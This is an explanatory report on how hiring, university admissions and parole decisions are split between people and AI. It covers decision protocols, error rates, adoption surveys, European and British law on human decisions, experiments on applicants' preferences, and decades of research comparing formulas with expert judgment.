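# Dividing hiring, admissions and parole decisions between people and AI

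## Hiring, admissions and parole decisions, and the roles AI can take in them

Employers, universities and parole boards make selection decisions, choosing on incomplete evidence who gets a job, a place to study or release from prison. Each decision depends partly on a prediction. An employer predicts who will do the work well and stay, a university predicts who will pass its courses, and a parole board predicts who will commit another crime. People have used tests and point scales to help make such predictions for about a century. Software now makes many of them too, so organizations have to choose which parts of each decision to give to software, which to give to people, and which of the two should check the other.

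### How the three decisions run

Hiring starts with a vacancy and a list of what the job requires. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) mapped the steps that one municipality follows for senior posts. Candidates submit a CV through tracking software. Recruiters and the hiring manager score each one separately on a four-grade scale, then meet to agree on a shortlist. Shortlisted candidates take a personality test and have an interview about their competences. A recruiter checks references, and the hiring manager, who is formally accountable for the choice, selects a candidate based on the recruiters' recommendation. Nobody formally records why one candidate was shortlisted and another wasn't, so even this all-human process is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

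Mass recruitment works differently. *Key findings*, part of a 2026 report by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a company that gets around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Reading them all would take 500 hours at three minutes each. The company instead gives a personality assessment to everyone who meets the basic requirements.

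The employer tries to predict job performance, or how long a person will stay. It also weighs salary, start date, the mix of skills already on the team and whether the candidate would accept an offer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment systems, separates qualification (evidence that someone meets the job's criteria) from preference (whether either side wants the match). A single "match score" can make the two hard to tell apart.

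In university admissions, an applicant submits grades and often test scores, essays and references. At selective universities, one or more readers rate the file, and an admissions office or a committee of academics makes the offer. Prospective supervisors usually assess doctoral applicants. Admissions decisions rely on predictions of academic success, usually measured by first-year grades or completion of the degree. A university also has a fixed number of places in each course, and it may want a class with varied backgrounds or give credit for what an applicant achieved in a poor school. Some national systems skip most of this and fill places by exam rank, so a formula without AI already makes the decision alone.

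Parole is the supervised release of a prisoner before the full sentence ends. The law or the sentence fixes when a prisoner becomes eligible. Staff then assemble a file on the offense, conduct in prison, courses completed and plans for housing and work. The file commonly includes a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely the prisoner is to reoffend. The score normally predicts a new arrest or conviction within a few years, which is not quite the same as a new crime. Parole board members read the file and usually hold a hearing, where victims may speak. They grant release with conditions, or refuse it and set a date for another review. The board may also weigh desert, meaning whether the prisoner has been punished enough for the offense, and a forecast is irrelevant to that question. Judges who decide on release before trial use similar scores, which estimate the chance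 of a new arrest or a missed court date.

Jobs and university places are limited, so selecting one applicant means rejecting another, and the standard an applicant must meet depends on who else applies. A parole board has no quota, so it could in principle release everyone it sees in a month, or nobody.

### Decision protocols and the roles of AI

A decision protocol is the set of written rules that say who or what gathers information, scores, recommends, decides, reviews and hears appeals. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from a business research center at MIT, splits any decision into framing, acting and learning. The split is useful here because it includes two jobs that are easy to leave out of a protocol, setting the criteria and later finding out how the chosen people did. The briefing also sorts decisions by how ambiguous they are and how much harm a mistake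 would do. But it measures that harm in financial, operational and reputational terms for the company, so wrongly rejecting a good applicant hardly counts.

AI can hold any of these roles in a protocol, or several at once:

| Role of the AI | What it does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Runs a chat interview, summarizes a prison file, extracts grades | Judge the person |
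| Scoring | Gives each file a number or grade | Work out how much the number should count |
| Recommending | Proposes an outcome, such as "interview" or "deny" | Accept the proposal or depart from it |
| First screening | Removes some people before anyone looks | Choose among the rest |
| Deciding subject to review | Settles each case provisionally | Check some or all of the outcomes |
| Deciding alone | Settles the case | Set the criteria beforehand, hear any appeal |
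| Auditing | Looks for errors in decisions that people made or drafted | Decide, and respond to what the audit turns up |

Most ways of dividing these decisions use one of three arrangements. In a human-only arrangement, people decide without AI. In an AI-assisted arrangement, people decide after seeing AI output. An override is a decision that departs from what the AI or score recommended. In an AI-only arrangement, the output determines the decision. A protocol can also combine these arrangements through deferral, a rule under which AI passes certain cases to a person instead of deciding them.

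Martin, Surani and colleagues, in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, describe a similar range of uses for AI in unemployment benefit claims, from making scanned forms readable, to checking draft decisions for errors, to proposing a preliminary ruling, to deciding claims outright. They argue that scrutiny should grow with the system's autonomy, and that treating every use as equally dangerous would block harmless ones. They also describe how people can audit AI, with agency staff regularly checking a random sample of its outputs for correctness and fairness. Unlike job applicants, benefit claimants don't compete with each other; each either meets the legal test or doesn't. The range still applies well enough to hiring.

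Zhao and Wei record a system's permission to act separately from its authority over the employment decision. The four levels of permission are to observe, recommend, prepare an action and execute it. A system with full permission to contact and interview candidates may have no authority to reject one. None of the 40 works they coded established that a system could safely hold final authority over hiring.

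### When an advisory tool decides

A written protocol may limit AI to advising, but actual practice may differ. Brännström and colleagues considered this problem before their municipality adopted an AI tool that interviews candidates by chat and ranks them. They compared three ways of fitting the tool into the hiring process.

- The tool only takes in applications and filters on hard requirements. People still score everyone who passes.
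- The tool's ranking replaces the separate scores by recruiters and manager, but the shortlist meeting still considers every candidate who passes the filter.
- The meeting goes too. Candidates above a cut-off proceed to tests and interviews, and those below it are out.

In the last version, no person ever sees the low-ranked candidates. The hiring manager still makes a real choice at the end, but only among people the tool let through. The middle version is harder to classify. The people in the room give every candidate some consideration, but they have not formed their own views beforehand. Agreeing with the ranking takes no effort, while disagreeing means opening the detailed scores candidate by candidate. That creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have changed the decision. This risk is inferred from the structure of the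 process, as Brännström and colleagues did not measure how recruiters behaved.

For *Recruitment rewired*, staff at the ICO, the British data protection regulator, talked with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of the employers thought they were using decision support, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example in which a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but reads the greens, looks at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. In the regulator's view, the manager has made a decision about the greens but rubber-stamped the reds, so the tool is advisory for candidates who score well but decisive for those who score badly. Under British law, the rubber-stamped rejections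 trigger extra safeguards.

The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so these findings can't show how common the pattern is. Employers' own accounts don't help much either. In DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a survey for Britain's technology ministry in early 2025, 84% of businesses using AI reported at least some human input or checking of its output, but the manager with the red files could truthfully have reported the same.

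### Three kinds of tool

Fixed point scales are the oldest of these tools. They assign points to a handful of facts and add them up; in parole, typical items are age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions. The sociologist Ernest Burgess built an early one for Illinois in 1928 from 21 factors. The weights may come from statistics or from a committee, but they stay the same until someone revises them, and anyone with the file can check the total by hand. The yes/no "kill questions" that the ICO found at the start of many application forms, such as whether the applicant has the right to work, are simpler still. The ICO doesn't count their output as a decision, because the software applies a static rule without evaluating the applicant.

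To train a model on past outcomes, a developer supplies records of old cases with their results, and the software finds the feature weights that best predict the result. The model's value depends heavily on which result the developer chose. Zhao and Wei describe how job platforms trained ranking systems on clicks, applications and messages because these are plentiful, while hires are few and come late. But a person may not apply for a job because they never saw it, which looks the same in the data as lack of interest. A model trained on past hiring decisions learns to imitate recruiters, who may not have chosen well. Training on job performance avoids that problem but has another, known as selective labels, which is that outcomes exist only for the people someone hired, admitted or released.

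Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can read an essay or a CV, compare candidates against written criteria, explain a rating and conduct an interview. According to Zhao and Wei, they entered recruiting from 2023. An employer can set one up with a page of instructions and no outcome data of its own, so it is easy to start using one and never validate it. Zhao and Wei warn that when such a model fills in a sparse CV, its plausible guesses can become false claims about the candidate.

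Real products combine these approaches. The municipality's chat tool used both fixed rules and language models, ignored CVs by design, and sent a minority of candidates to human evaluators instead. The recruiter who received the ranked list could not see which candidates had gone to human evaluators.

### Counting errors

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them are suitable. A screener, human or machine, passes 150, of whom 75 are suitable.

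| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Rejected | 25 | 825 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The predicted label here is "suitable". A false positive is a case that wrongly gets this label, as the 75 unsuitable people who passed did. A false negative is a case that wrongly fails to get it, as with the 25 suitable people the screener rejected. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people who passed, 75 out of 900, or 8.3%. The false negative rate is the share of suitable people who were rejected, 25 out of 100, or 25%.

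The screener passes 8.3% of the unsuitable people, but the top row shows that half the people it passes are unsuitable. Both figures are correct. They divide the same 75 people by different totals, so a vendor and a critic can each choose the figure that supports their case. Overall accuracy is a worse guide, because the screener is right about 900 people in 1,000, and so is a screener that rejects everybody. The screener does do better than chance. Of the 150 people it passes, 75 are suitable, five times as many as the 15 or so expected if 150 people were drawn by lot.

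The base rate, the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, is 10% in this pool. If it were 30% and both of the screener's error rates stayed the same, about 79% of those who passed would be suitable.

In parole the label is usually "will reoffend", which reverses what the two errors mean for the person being judged. A false positive is a person scored as dangerous who would not have reoffended. A false negative is a person scored as safe who goes on to commit a crime. False negatives make the news, while people wrongly scored as dangerous may stay in prison, where nobody can find out that the forecast was wrong.

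### How common these uses are in 2026

Official statistics measure businesses' overall use of AI far better than its use in selection. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 37% of those with at least 250 employees did. Most businesses that use AI use it for only a few functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on the same survey program, lists sales and marketing, strategy and IT as the most common, so hiring isn't among the top three. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from around 12% in late 2023.

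Surveys of people who work in hiring give higher numbers. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction* (2026) cites surveys by the Society for Human Resource Management, an American professional body, which found that 43% of organizations used AI for HR tasks in 2025, up from 26% a year earlier. Among 1,725 respondents in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), a hiring experiment, 36.3% used AI for HR purposes at least weekly, and 26.2% never did. HR tasks include writing job advertisements, so these figures don't show what share of applicants AI screens or rejects.

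Even limited figures like these don't exist for universities and parole boards. The American figures cover businesses, and the DSIT survey excluded education and public administration. American parole boards have routinely used risk scores for decades, mostly point scales that they read alongside the rest of the file. The use of AI to read admissions files is more recent.

### Four views

People who accept all of the above still disagree about who should decide. Some think a person should make every final decision, even if AI contributes earlier. Others would let AI decide alone wherever it selects better than people do. A third group would have AI decide the cases it handles reliably and leave the rest to a person. Some critics reject the premise these views share, arguing that a forecast of what someone will do, whether made by a person or a machine, is the wrong basis for deciding what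 happens to them.

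## The case for leaving the final decision to a person

People who want a person to make the final decision don't object to AI that reads files, scores them or suggests an outcome. But they want a person to consider each case before an employer rejects an applicant or a parole board keeps someone in prison. That person should be able to decide differently and have to answer for the result.

### What a person adds

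Files are incomplete and sometimes wrong. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, missed out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one person looked into it. Missing facts cause the same trouble as false ones. A parole file may show that a prisoner dropped out of a drug program but not that the prison cancelled it. A board member can ask about that at the hearing, while a model can take it into account only if somebody recorded it.

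Even if the file is complete and correct, many people would dislike being judged by a formula. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Reuben Binns (2022) expresses this objection as a principle of individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalization from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this principle. A model trained on past outcomes compares and generalizes. More details about an applicant let it compare her with a smaller, more similar group, but its assessment still depends on how other people turned out.

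Binns distinguishes individual justice from consistency and nondiscrimination, and these can conflict. If two applicants have identical records and a reader favors one because of a moving letter, the other may fairly ask why the outcomes differed. Binns also warns that people may apply their judgment unevenly. The manager in the ICO's example does this by reading the green files and only glancing at the red ones. The candidates the tool marked down then get the least individual attention, though they are the ones a bad generalization would hurt.

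A person can also give reasons and be answerable for them. A prisoner refused parole can ask a board member which part of the release plan fell short, and argue with the answer. A language model can write a fluent explanation, but it can't lose its job or be called to a hearing. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, an article on public law, warns that an algorithm placed between an official and the person affected may displace the human commitment and moral agency behind the decision. It argues that handing a decision to an algorithm is unproblematic only where the legislature left little discretion and the task breaks down into explicit rules. By that test, an agency could safely automate a check on whether an applicant holds the required license, but not a judgment about a prisoner's remorse. Paul Daly argues in *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice*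 that, to be legitimate, government decisions need officials who exercise discretion in light of the individual's circumstances, and that too much automation removes this discretion.

Pope Leo XIV took a similar position on October 30, 2026, when he told a Vatican gathering of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He added that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. Parole is plainly a decision about freedom, but hiring and admissions fit his categories less obviously. "Oversight" is also a looser demand than a human final decision, since someone who monitors a system and can stop it is overseeing it, and European law has the same ambiguity.

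### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

Huq tells Catherine Taylor's story to argue against the conclusion most readers draw from it. He notes that people choose a model's training data, its inputs and the outcome it predicts, so every machine decision already contains human judgment. A right to a human decision therefore adds something only if it guarantees human judgment later, after the machine has classified a particular person. He then considers the possible grounds for such a right against the state and rejects them all.

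Huq's reply to the Taylor case is that people whom the machine judged correctly will also appeal, and some will win. He calls them the Elizabeth Taylors. Wealth and social class will partly determine who appeals, and a reviewer has no easy way to tell true stories from false ones. Reversing a correct decision also harms other people. In a bail case it may lead to a violent crime, and in a welfare case it uses money that a needier person could have had. As a precedent, Huq cites the US Supreme Court's 2005 decision to end the binding force of the federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very elementary algorithm. Judges regained discretion, and the differences between their sentences grew, almost doubling in some jurisdictions. Some studies found that racial disparities grew as well.

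He doubts that basing a forecast on generalizations is unjust to the individual. Governments rely on population-wide evidence when they require seatbelts, and he asks why parole should be different. He does see a difference when the question is what somebody did, and he explains it with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has evidence that depends on the color at that moment. The laptop's owner, who is out and infers "blue" from the odds, would have believed the same thing whatever the color. If the state punishes people on the owner's kind of evidence, it can't deter them, because they would be punished whatever they did. So statistics could support a forecast that a prisoner will reoffend, but they are a poor basis for finding that he started a fight last March.

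Huq also finds appeals to dignity unconvincing. In a crowded court or welfare office, a powerful stranger ranks people in minutes, airs their flaws in public and may simply dislike them, so some might prefer a machine. Human officials often give no reasons for their decisions, and the Supreme Court turns away cases without explanation. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", and would have people audit the whole system instead of reviewing cases one at a time.

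Much of this depends on the machine being good. Where it is flawed, Huq's remedy is to build a better one, which does little for the people it has already rejected. He also concedes in a footnote that he may have no complete response to the claim that a state's moral authority rests on citizens taking part in decisions about them, though he doesn't find the claim compelling. Answerability is therefore the part of the case for human decisions that better predictions can't settle. The argument from unrecorded facts, however, has weakened since 2020. Risk tools then mostly used the fields their designers had set up, whereas a language model can read a prisoner's own account of why he left a drug program.

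### How European and British law adopted the idea

The main legal version of the right is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organization relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The GDPR doesn't cover criminal justice authorities, but a companion directive restricts their solely automated decisions. American courts have gone less far, though Wisconsin's Supreme Court held in 2016 that a risk score may not be the determinative factor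 in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community.

The word "solely" left an obvious way around Article 22. A bank employee could refuse a loan because of a credit agency's score, and the bank could say that a person had decided. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A rejected loan applicant had asked SCHUFA how it calculated the score. SCHUFA would not disclose the weights it used, and argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. On SCHUFA's reading, the duty to explain the decision would have fallen only on the lender, which would not have known how the score was calculated.

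That ruling concerned credit, but a firm that sells match scores to employers may be in a similar position. If recruiters reject nearly everyone below a cut-off, the vendor's score could count as the decision, even if a recruiter sends the rejection email.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and then relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organization may now make most significant decisions by software alone, provided it tells people, lets them respond, and offers them human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. So an employer in Manchester can generally let AI reject applicants and offer a human review afterwards, while an employer in Munich must first qualify for one of the GDPR's exceptions. Public bodies' decisions are also subject to judicial review. Lord Sales (2025),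 a justice of the UK Supreme Court, expects judicial review to fill gaps between regulatory regimes in many common law countries.

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, takes another route. Instead of giving individuals an opt-out, it puts duties on the organizations that build and use a system. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and all three kinds of selection decision are on the list:

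- employers' use of AI to filter applications or evaluate candidates
- universities' use of AI to determine who gets in
- law enforcement authorities' use of AI to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, a category that includes bodies carrying out criminal sentences

A fixed point scale may fall outside the Act altogether, because its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people.

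Human oversight under Article 14 aims to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025, *AI and Human Oversight*). Developers must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign this job to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Neither article requires a person to make the final decision in each case. For remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition at a distance, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no equivalent rule for rejecting a job applicant.

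These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for employment, education and law enforcement uses, the National Law Review reports. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until December 2027, an applicant in the EU who wants a human decision has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

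### Do the people being judged want a human?

The best evidence on what job seekers want from hiring systems is the September 2026 conjoint experiment in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction*. Each of 1,919 American job seekers saw eight pairs of hiring systems and picked the one they would rather face from each pair. The systems' features varied at random, so that researchers could work out how much each feature mattered. These features were who decided, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether it offered an explanation, a human option from the start, human re-review after a rejection, and an independent bias audit.

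| Feature | Change in the probability of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests, human decides (instead of AI alone) | +0.287 |
| AI screens first, human decides (instead of AI alone) | +0.257 |
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |
| Appeal to a human after rejection | +0.156 |
| Opt-out to a human from the start | +0.129 |
| Explanation | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 |

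Since respondents had to pick one system from every pair, the average system won half the time. The first two rows then imply that systems in which AI decided alone won about 32% of the time, and those in which a human decided after seeing AI suggestions won about 61%. Having a human decide mattered about as much to applicants as removing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections.

The study also tested why applicants value these features. If they want an appeal because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more in a system that wrongly rejects 30% of good candidates than in one that rejects 10%. But the value of the appeal, the opt-out and the audit hardly changed as the error rate rose, and the results rule out a change of more than 0.05 for each. Having a human involved added 0.285 to a system's chances when it wrongly rejected 10% of good candidates, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. The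 drop at 30% disappears under a different statistical model, so it is not good evidence that people want humans less when machines make more mistakes, and there is no sign that they want them more.

Applicants may value a human decision and a right of appeal partly as a mark of respect, regardless of their effect on accuracy. That would support the dignity argument that Huq dismissed. But respondents may also have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made so many mistakes, and the study's design can't separate these explanations.

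A smaller result makes this study harder to use in defense of human judgment. Respondents only slightly preferred a human who decides after AI suggestions to a human who decides after AI screening, by 0.030, and the gap did not widen as errors rose. Yet with AI screening, no person sees the applicants whom the AI screens out. Respondents wanted a human in the process but seem to have cared much less whether that human would read their own application.

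*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) put money at stake, which choices between hypothetical systems do not. In the study, 1,191 people in Britain did timed sums and then wrote a short job application about their motivation, strategy and performance. Evaluators scored the applications in groups of four. Candidates could take a guaranteed £4, or apply and receive £16 if they ranked first and nothing otherwise. Applying was therefore worth more on average than the guaranteed £4 for anyone with a better than one-in-four chance of ranking first. Each candidate made this choice under four arrangements.

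| Who scored the application | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| Human, after seeing the AI's score | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| AI, after seeing the human's score | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| AI only | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Moving from human-only to AI-only scoring lowered the share of people who applied by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. Giving a human the final say reversed most of the drop among men and about half of the drop among women. The people deterred were mainly those who had avoided competing for pay earlier in the experiment. Women in that group received the highest scores of any group when the AI judged alone, but they underestimated their chances, and only 19% of them applied. An employer that switched to AI-only scoring would therefore have deterred some of the people its system would have rated highest.

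The effects are small, the AI was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and solving arithmetic puzzles is very different from pursuing a career. Field evidence is also mixed. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a study of technology hiring in which the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled the share of women among top applicants. In another field experiment, most applicants who could choose their interviewer picked the AI. Both experiments described here also concern hiring, where a person who dislikes the process can apply elsewhere, while a prisoner can't choose a different parole board.

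### If the human only signs

Critics say that a person at the end of the process may change nothing. A recruiter with 200 recommendations to clear in a morning will sign off on them without judging the candidates. Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people can't do the checking such policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate. Applicants also can't ask a nominal reviewer to reconsider, as they could with an appeal. In an earlier lending study that the conjoint researchers cite, adding a human supervisor made no difference to how fair people thought the process was.

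Defenders reply that they want a meaningful review, which a signature alone doesn't provide. In their guidance on Article 22, European data protection authorities required oversight to be more than a token gesture, carried out by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Britain's 2025 Act likewise treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". On this view, the recruiter with 200 approvals is breaking the rule, so the example is not an argument against the rule itself. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points to a practical weakness in this reply: Article 22 in effect calls for a human in the loop without saying how to judge the quality of the review.

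The reply works as a statement of principle, but carrying it out takes a lot of staff time. If the company with 10,000 applications for 100 roles must have a person properly consider every rejection, people still have to read about 9,900 files, and AI has saved almost no time. The company could have people read only some of the rejected files, but then it has to decide which applicants get individual justice.

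## The case for letting AI decide where it selects better

A company that can't properly read the 9,900 applications it rejects could let software reject them. People who favor this would allow it only in the kinds of cases where the software predicts the outcome the organization cares about better than its staff do. People would still set the goal and the criteria. But when the software predicts better, leaving the final decision to people means rejecting more good applicants and keeping more harmless prisoners in prison. The evidence for this view predates computers and mostly concerns predictions made with simple arithmetic.

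### Experts against formulas

Ernest Burgess based his 1928 parole scale on the records of 3,000 men from three Illinois prisons. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reprinted the results for 1,000 of them. The scale used 21 factors and gave a man one point for each factor on which he belonged to a group that violated parole less often than average. Of the 68 men with 16 points or more, 1.5% violated parole, compared with 76% of the 25 men with four or fewer.

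Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the point count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. They also left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl say experts decided beforehand which factors were favorable. But if Schuessler's account is right, Burgess tested his scale on the same men he had used to build it, which would make it look more accurate than it was.

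The scale separated the extremes well, but most men were in between. About 285 of the 1,000 violated parole, so a board that predicted success for everybody would have been wrong about 285 times. Predicting failure for the 110 men with six points or fewer would have cut the errors by 15%, to about 243. Schuessler cites a review of 22 published parole tables that found an average improvement of 16%. Illinois started giving such forecasts to its parole board in 1933. In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, Burgess (1936) still expected board members to use their own judgment.

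In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining facts about a person: clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs them mentally, and statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines them. About 20 studies had compared the two by then, and by Grove and Meehl's count, the statistical method did at least as well in every one.

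One of those studies, from 1943, compared counselors' predictions of college freshmen's grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counselors had that information, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They did about as well as the equation for women and worse for men. So the interview, which is supposed to reveal what the file leaves out, gave them no visible advantage.

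Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that even a crude formula could compete with human judgment. He put facts such as test scores and grades on a common scale and added them up with equal weights. The table gives the correlation between each set of predictions and what happened later, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Source of the prediction | First-year grades, Illinois | Later faculty ratings, Oregon |
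|---|---|---|
| People | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Formula imitating those people | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Formula with random weights | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Formula with weights fitted to data, tested on other cases | 0.57 | 0.38 |

Both columns concern psychology graduate students. Equal weights beat fitted ones here because weights fitted to a small sample reflect its chance patterns. Dawes thought fitted weights might need 15 or 20 cases per factor before they did better.

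The Oregon comparison used an actual admissions committee, but it is weaker than it looks because the figure of 0.19 rests on only 23 students. The committee had also already rejected the applicants it rated lowest, so the comparison leaves them out, a problem known as selective labels. In Illinois the judges were other graduate students, not admissions staff, but the gap between them and the formulas is harder to dismiss.

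Dawes thought experts were still useful, because they chose the facts that went into these formulas and knew whether each one should raise or lower the score. He describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each and then rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did.

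A formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with later ratings, compared with 0.2 for the committee's. A dean told Dawes that this was hardly an improvement, because "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that a correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation in ratings, and 0.2 for only 4%. Much of the remaining variation might be luck, which no interviewer could foresee either.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled the results of earlier studies that compared formulas with experts. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In an earlier count by Grove and Meehl from the same project, 64 of 136 studies favored the formula, 64 were roughly even and 8 favored the experts. A study counted as favoring one side only if the difference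 was at least about as large as 60% correct against 50%. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and the eight studies that favored them had nothing obvious in common.

When a formula and a human predict equally well, Grove and Meehl favor the formula because it usually costs less. Someone who wants an accountable decision-maker could just as reasonably favor the human. The studies also covered subjects as different as medical diagnosis and bankruptcy, and all of them predate language models. They are good evidence about formulas that combine recorded facts, but much weaker evidence about software that reads an essay.

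### Why consistency helps

A formula gives identical files identical scores, but a person may score the same file differently at different times of day, and two people may disagree about it.

Suppose two applicants' files deserve scores of 70 and 64, and a reader is equally likely to score each file 8 points too low, correctly, or 8 points too high. The table shows which applicant gets the higher score in each of the nine equally likely combinations.

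| | Weaker file scored 56 | Scored 64 | Scored 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stronger file scored 62** | Stronger | Weaker | Weaker |
| **Scored 70** | Stronger | Stronger | Weaker |
| **Scored 78** | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |

Suppose a reviewer choosing between two applicants picks the wrong one a third of the time. Her scoring errors cancel out over hundreds of files, but that doesn't help the person who should have gotten the job. A formula that scored every file 5 points too low would still rank the two applicants correctly.

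Differences between readers cause the same problem. If a strict reader takes 5 points off everyone and a lenient one adds 5, their scores are also right on average. But if the strict reader gets the stronger file and the lenient one gets the weaker, the stronger file scores 65 and the weaker 69. An employer can reduce both problems by having several people read each file and averaging their scores, but this multiplies the cost.

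Random variation also lowers correlations by a predictable amount. If half the variance in a judge's scores is random, a method that would otherwise correlate 0.50 with later grades correlates only about 0.35 (0.50 times the square root of one half). This drop is close to the gap in Illinois between the judges and the formulas that imitated them. The formulas' advantage seems to come mostly from adding up relevant facts the same way every time, because Dawes's random weights did as well in Illinois as the imitations. Researchers had first explained the gap by saying that the formulas also kept the judges' expertise, and the random weights undermine that part of the explanation.

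A consistent formula can still be wrong. If it undervalues people who changed careers, it will do so for every such applicant. Some software isn't consistent, either. A language model can score the same file differently on separate runs, or after the vendor updates it, so an employer would have to fix the version and settings and check that repeated runs agree.

### When managers overruled a hiring test

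In the studies above, people and formulas mostly made separate predictions. Employers more often give managers the score and let them overrule it. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied the effects of this practice using records of nearly 266,000 hires at 15 firms. The jobs were low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call center work. Half of the workers who had left stayed no more than 99 days, and the firms paid for weeks of training, so the economists mainly judged hires by how long they stayed.

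The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. After a location adopted the test, its new hires stayed about 25% longer. Managers still made many exceptions, in which they hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was not hired. On average, they made 22% of the exceptions they could have made, given who had applied and how many people they needed.

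A manager might make an exception because she learned something useful in the interview, or because she liked the applicant or misjudged him. The data don't show her reasons. But managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires, when they should have had better ones if they were mostly acting on good information. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants to choose from, and found that hires stayed about 6% less time for each standard deviation increase in a manager's exception rate.

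To check whether those managers had simply faced a weak group of greens, the economists looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and who started work in a later one. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than those reds. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is too imprecise to be very informative. The economists also found no sign that managers were trading length of stay for productivity, though they had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires.

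The records don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green turned the job down. The main result held when the economists looked only at months with enough greens to fill every vacancy. They also warn that a manager's judgment may be more useful in skilled work or teamwork. Managers at every firm in the study kept the power to decide, and the 25% improvement came when they had the test to help them. The study therefore supports reducing overrides more strongly than it supports eliminating them.

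### Cost, audits and the human veto

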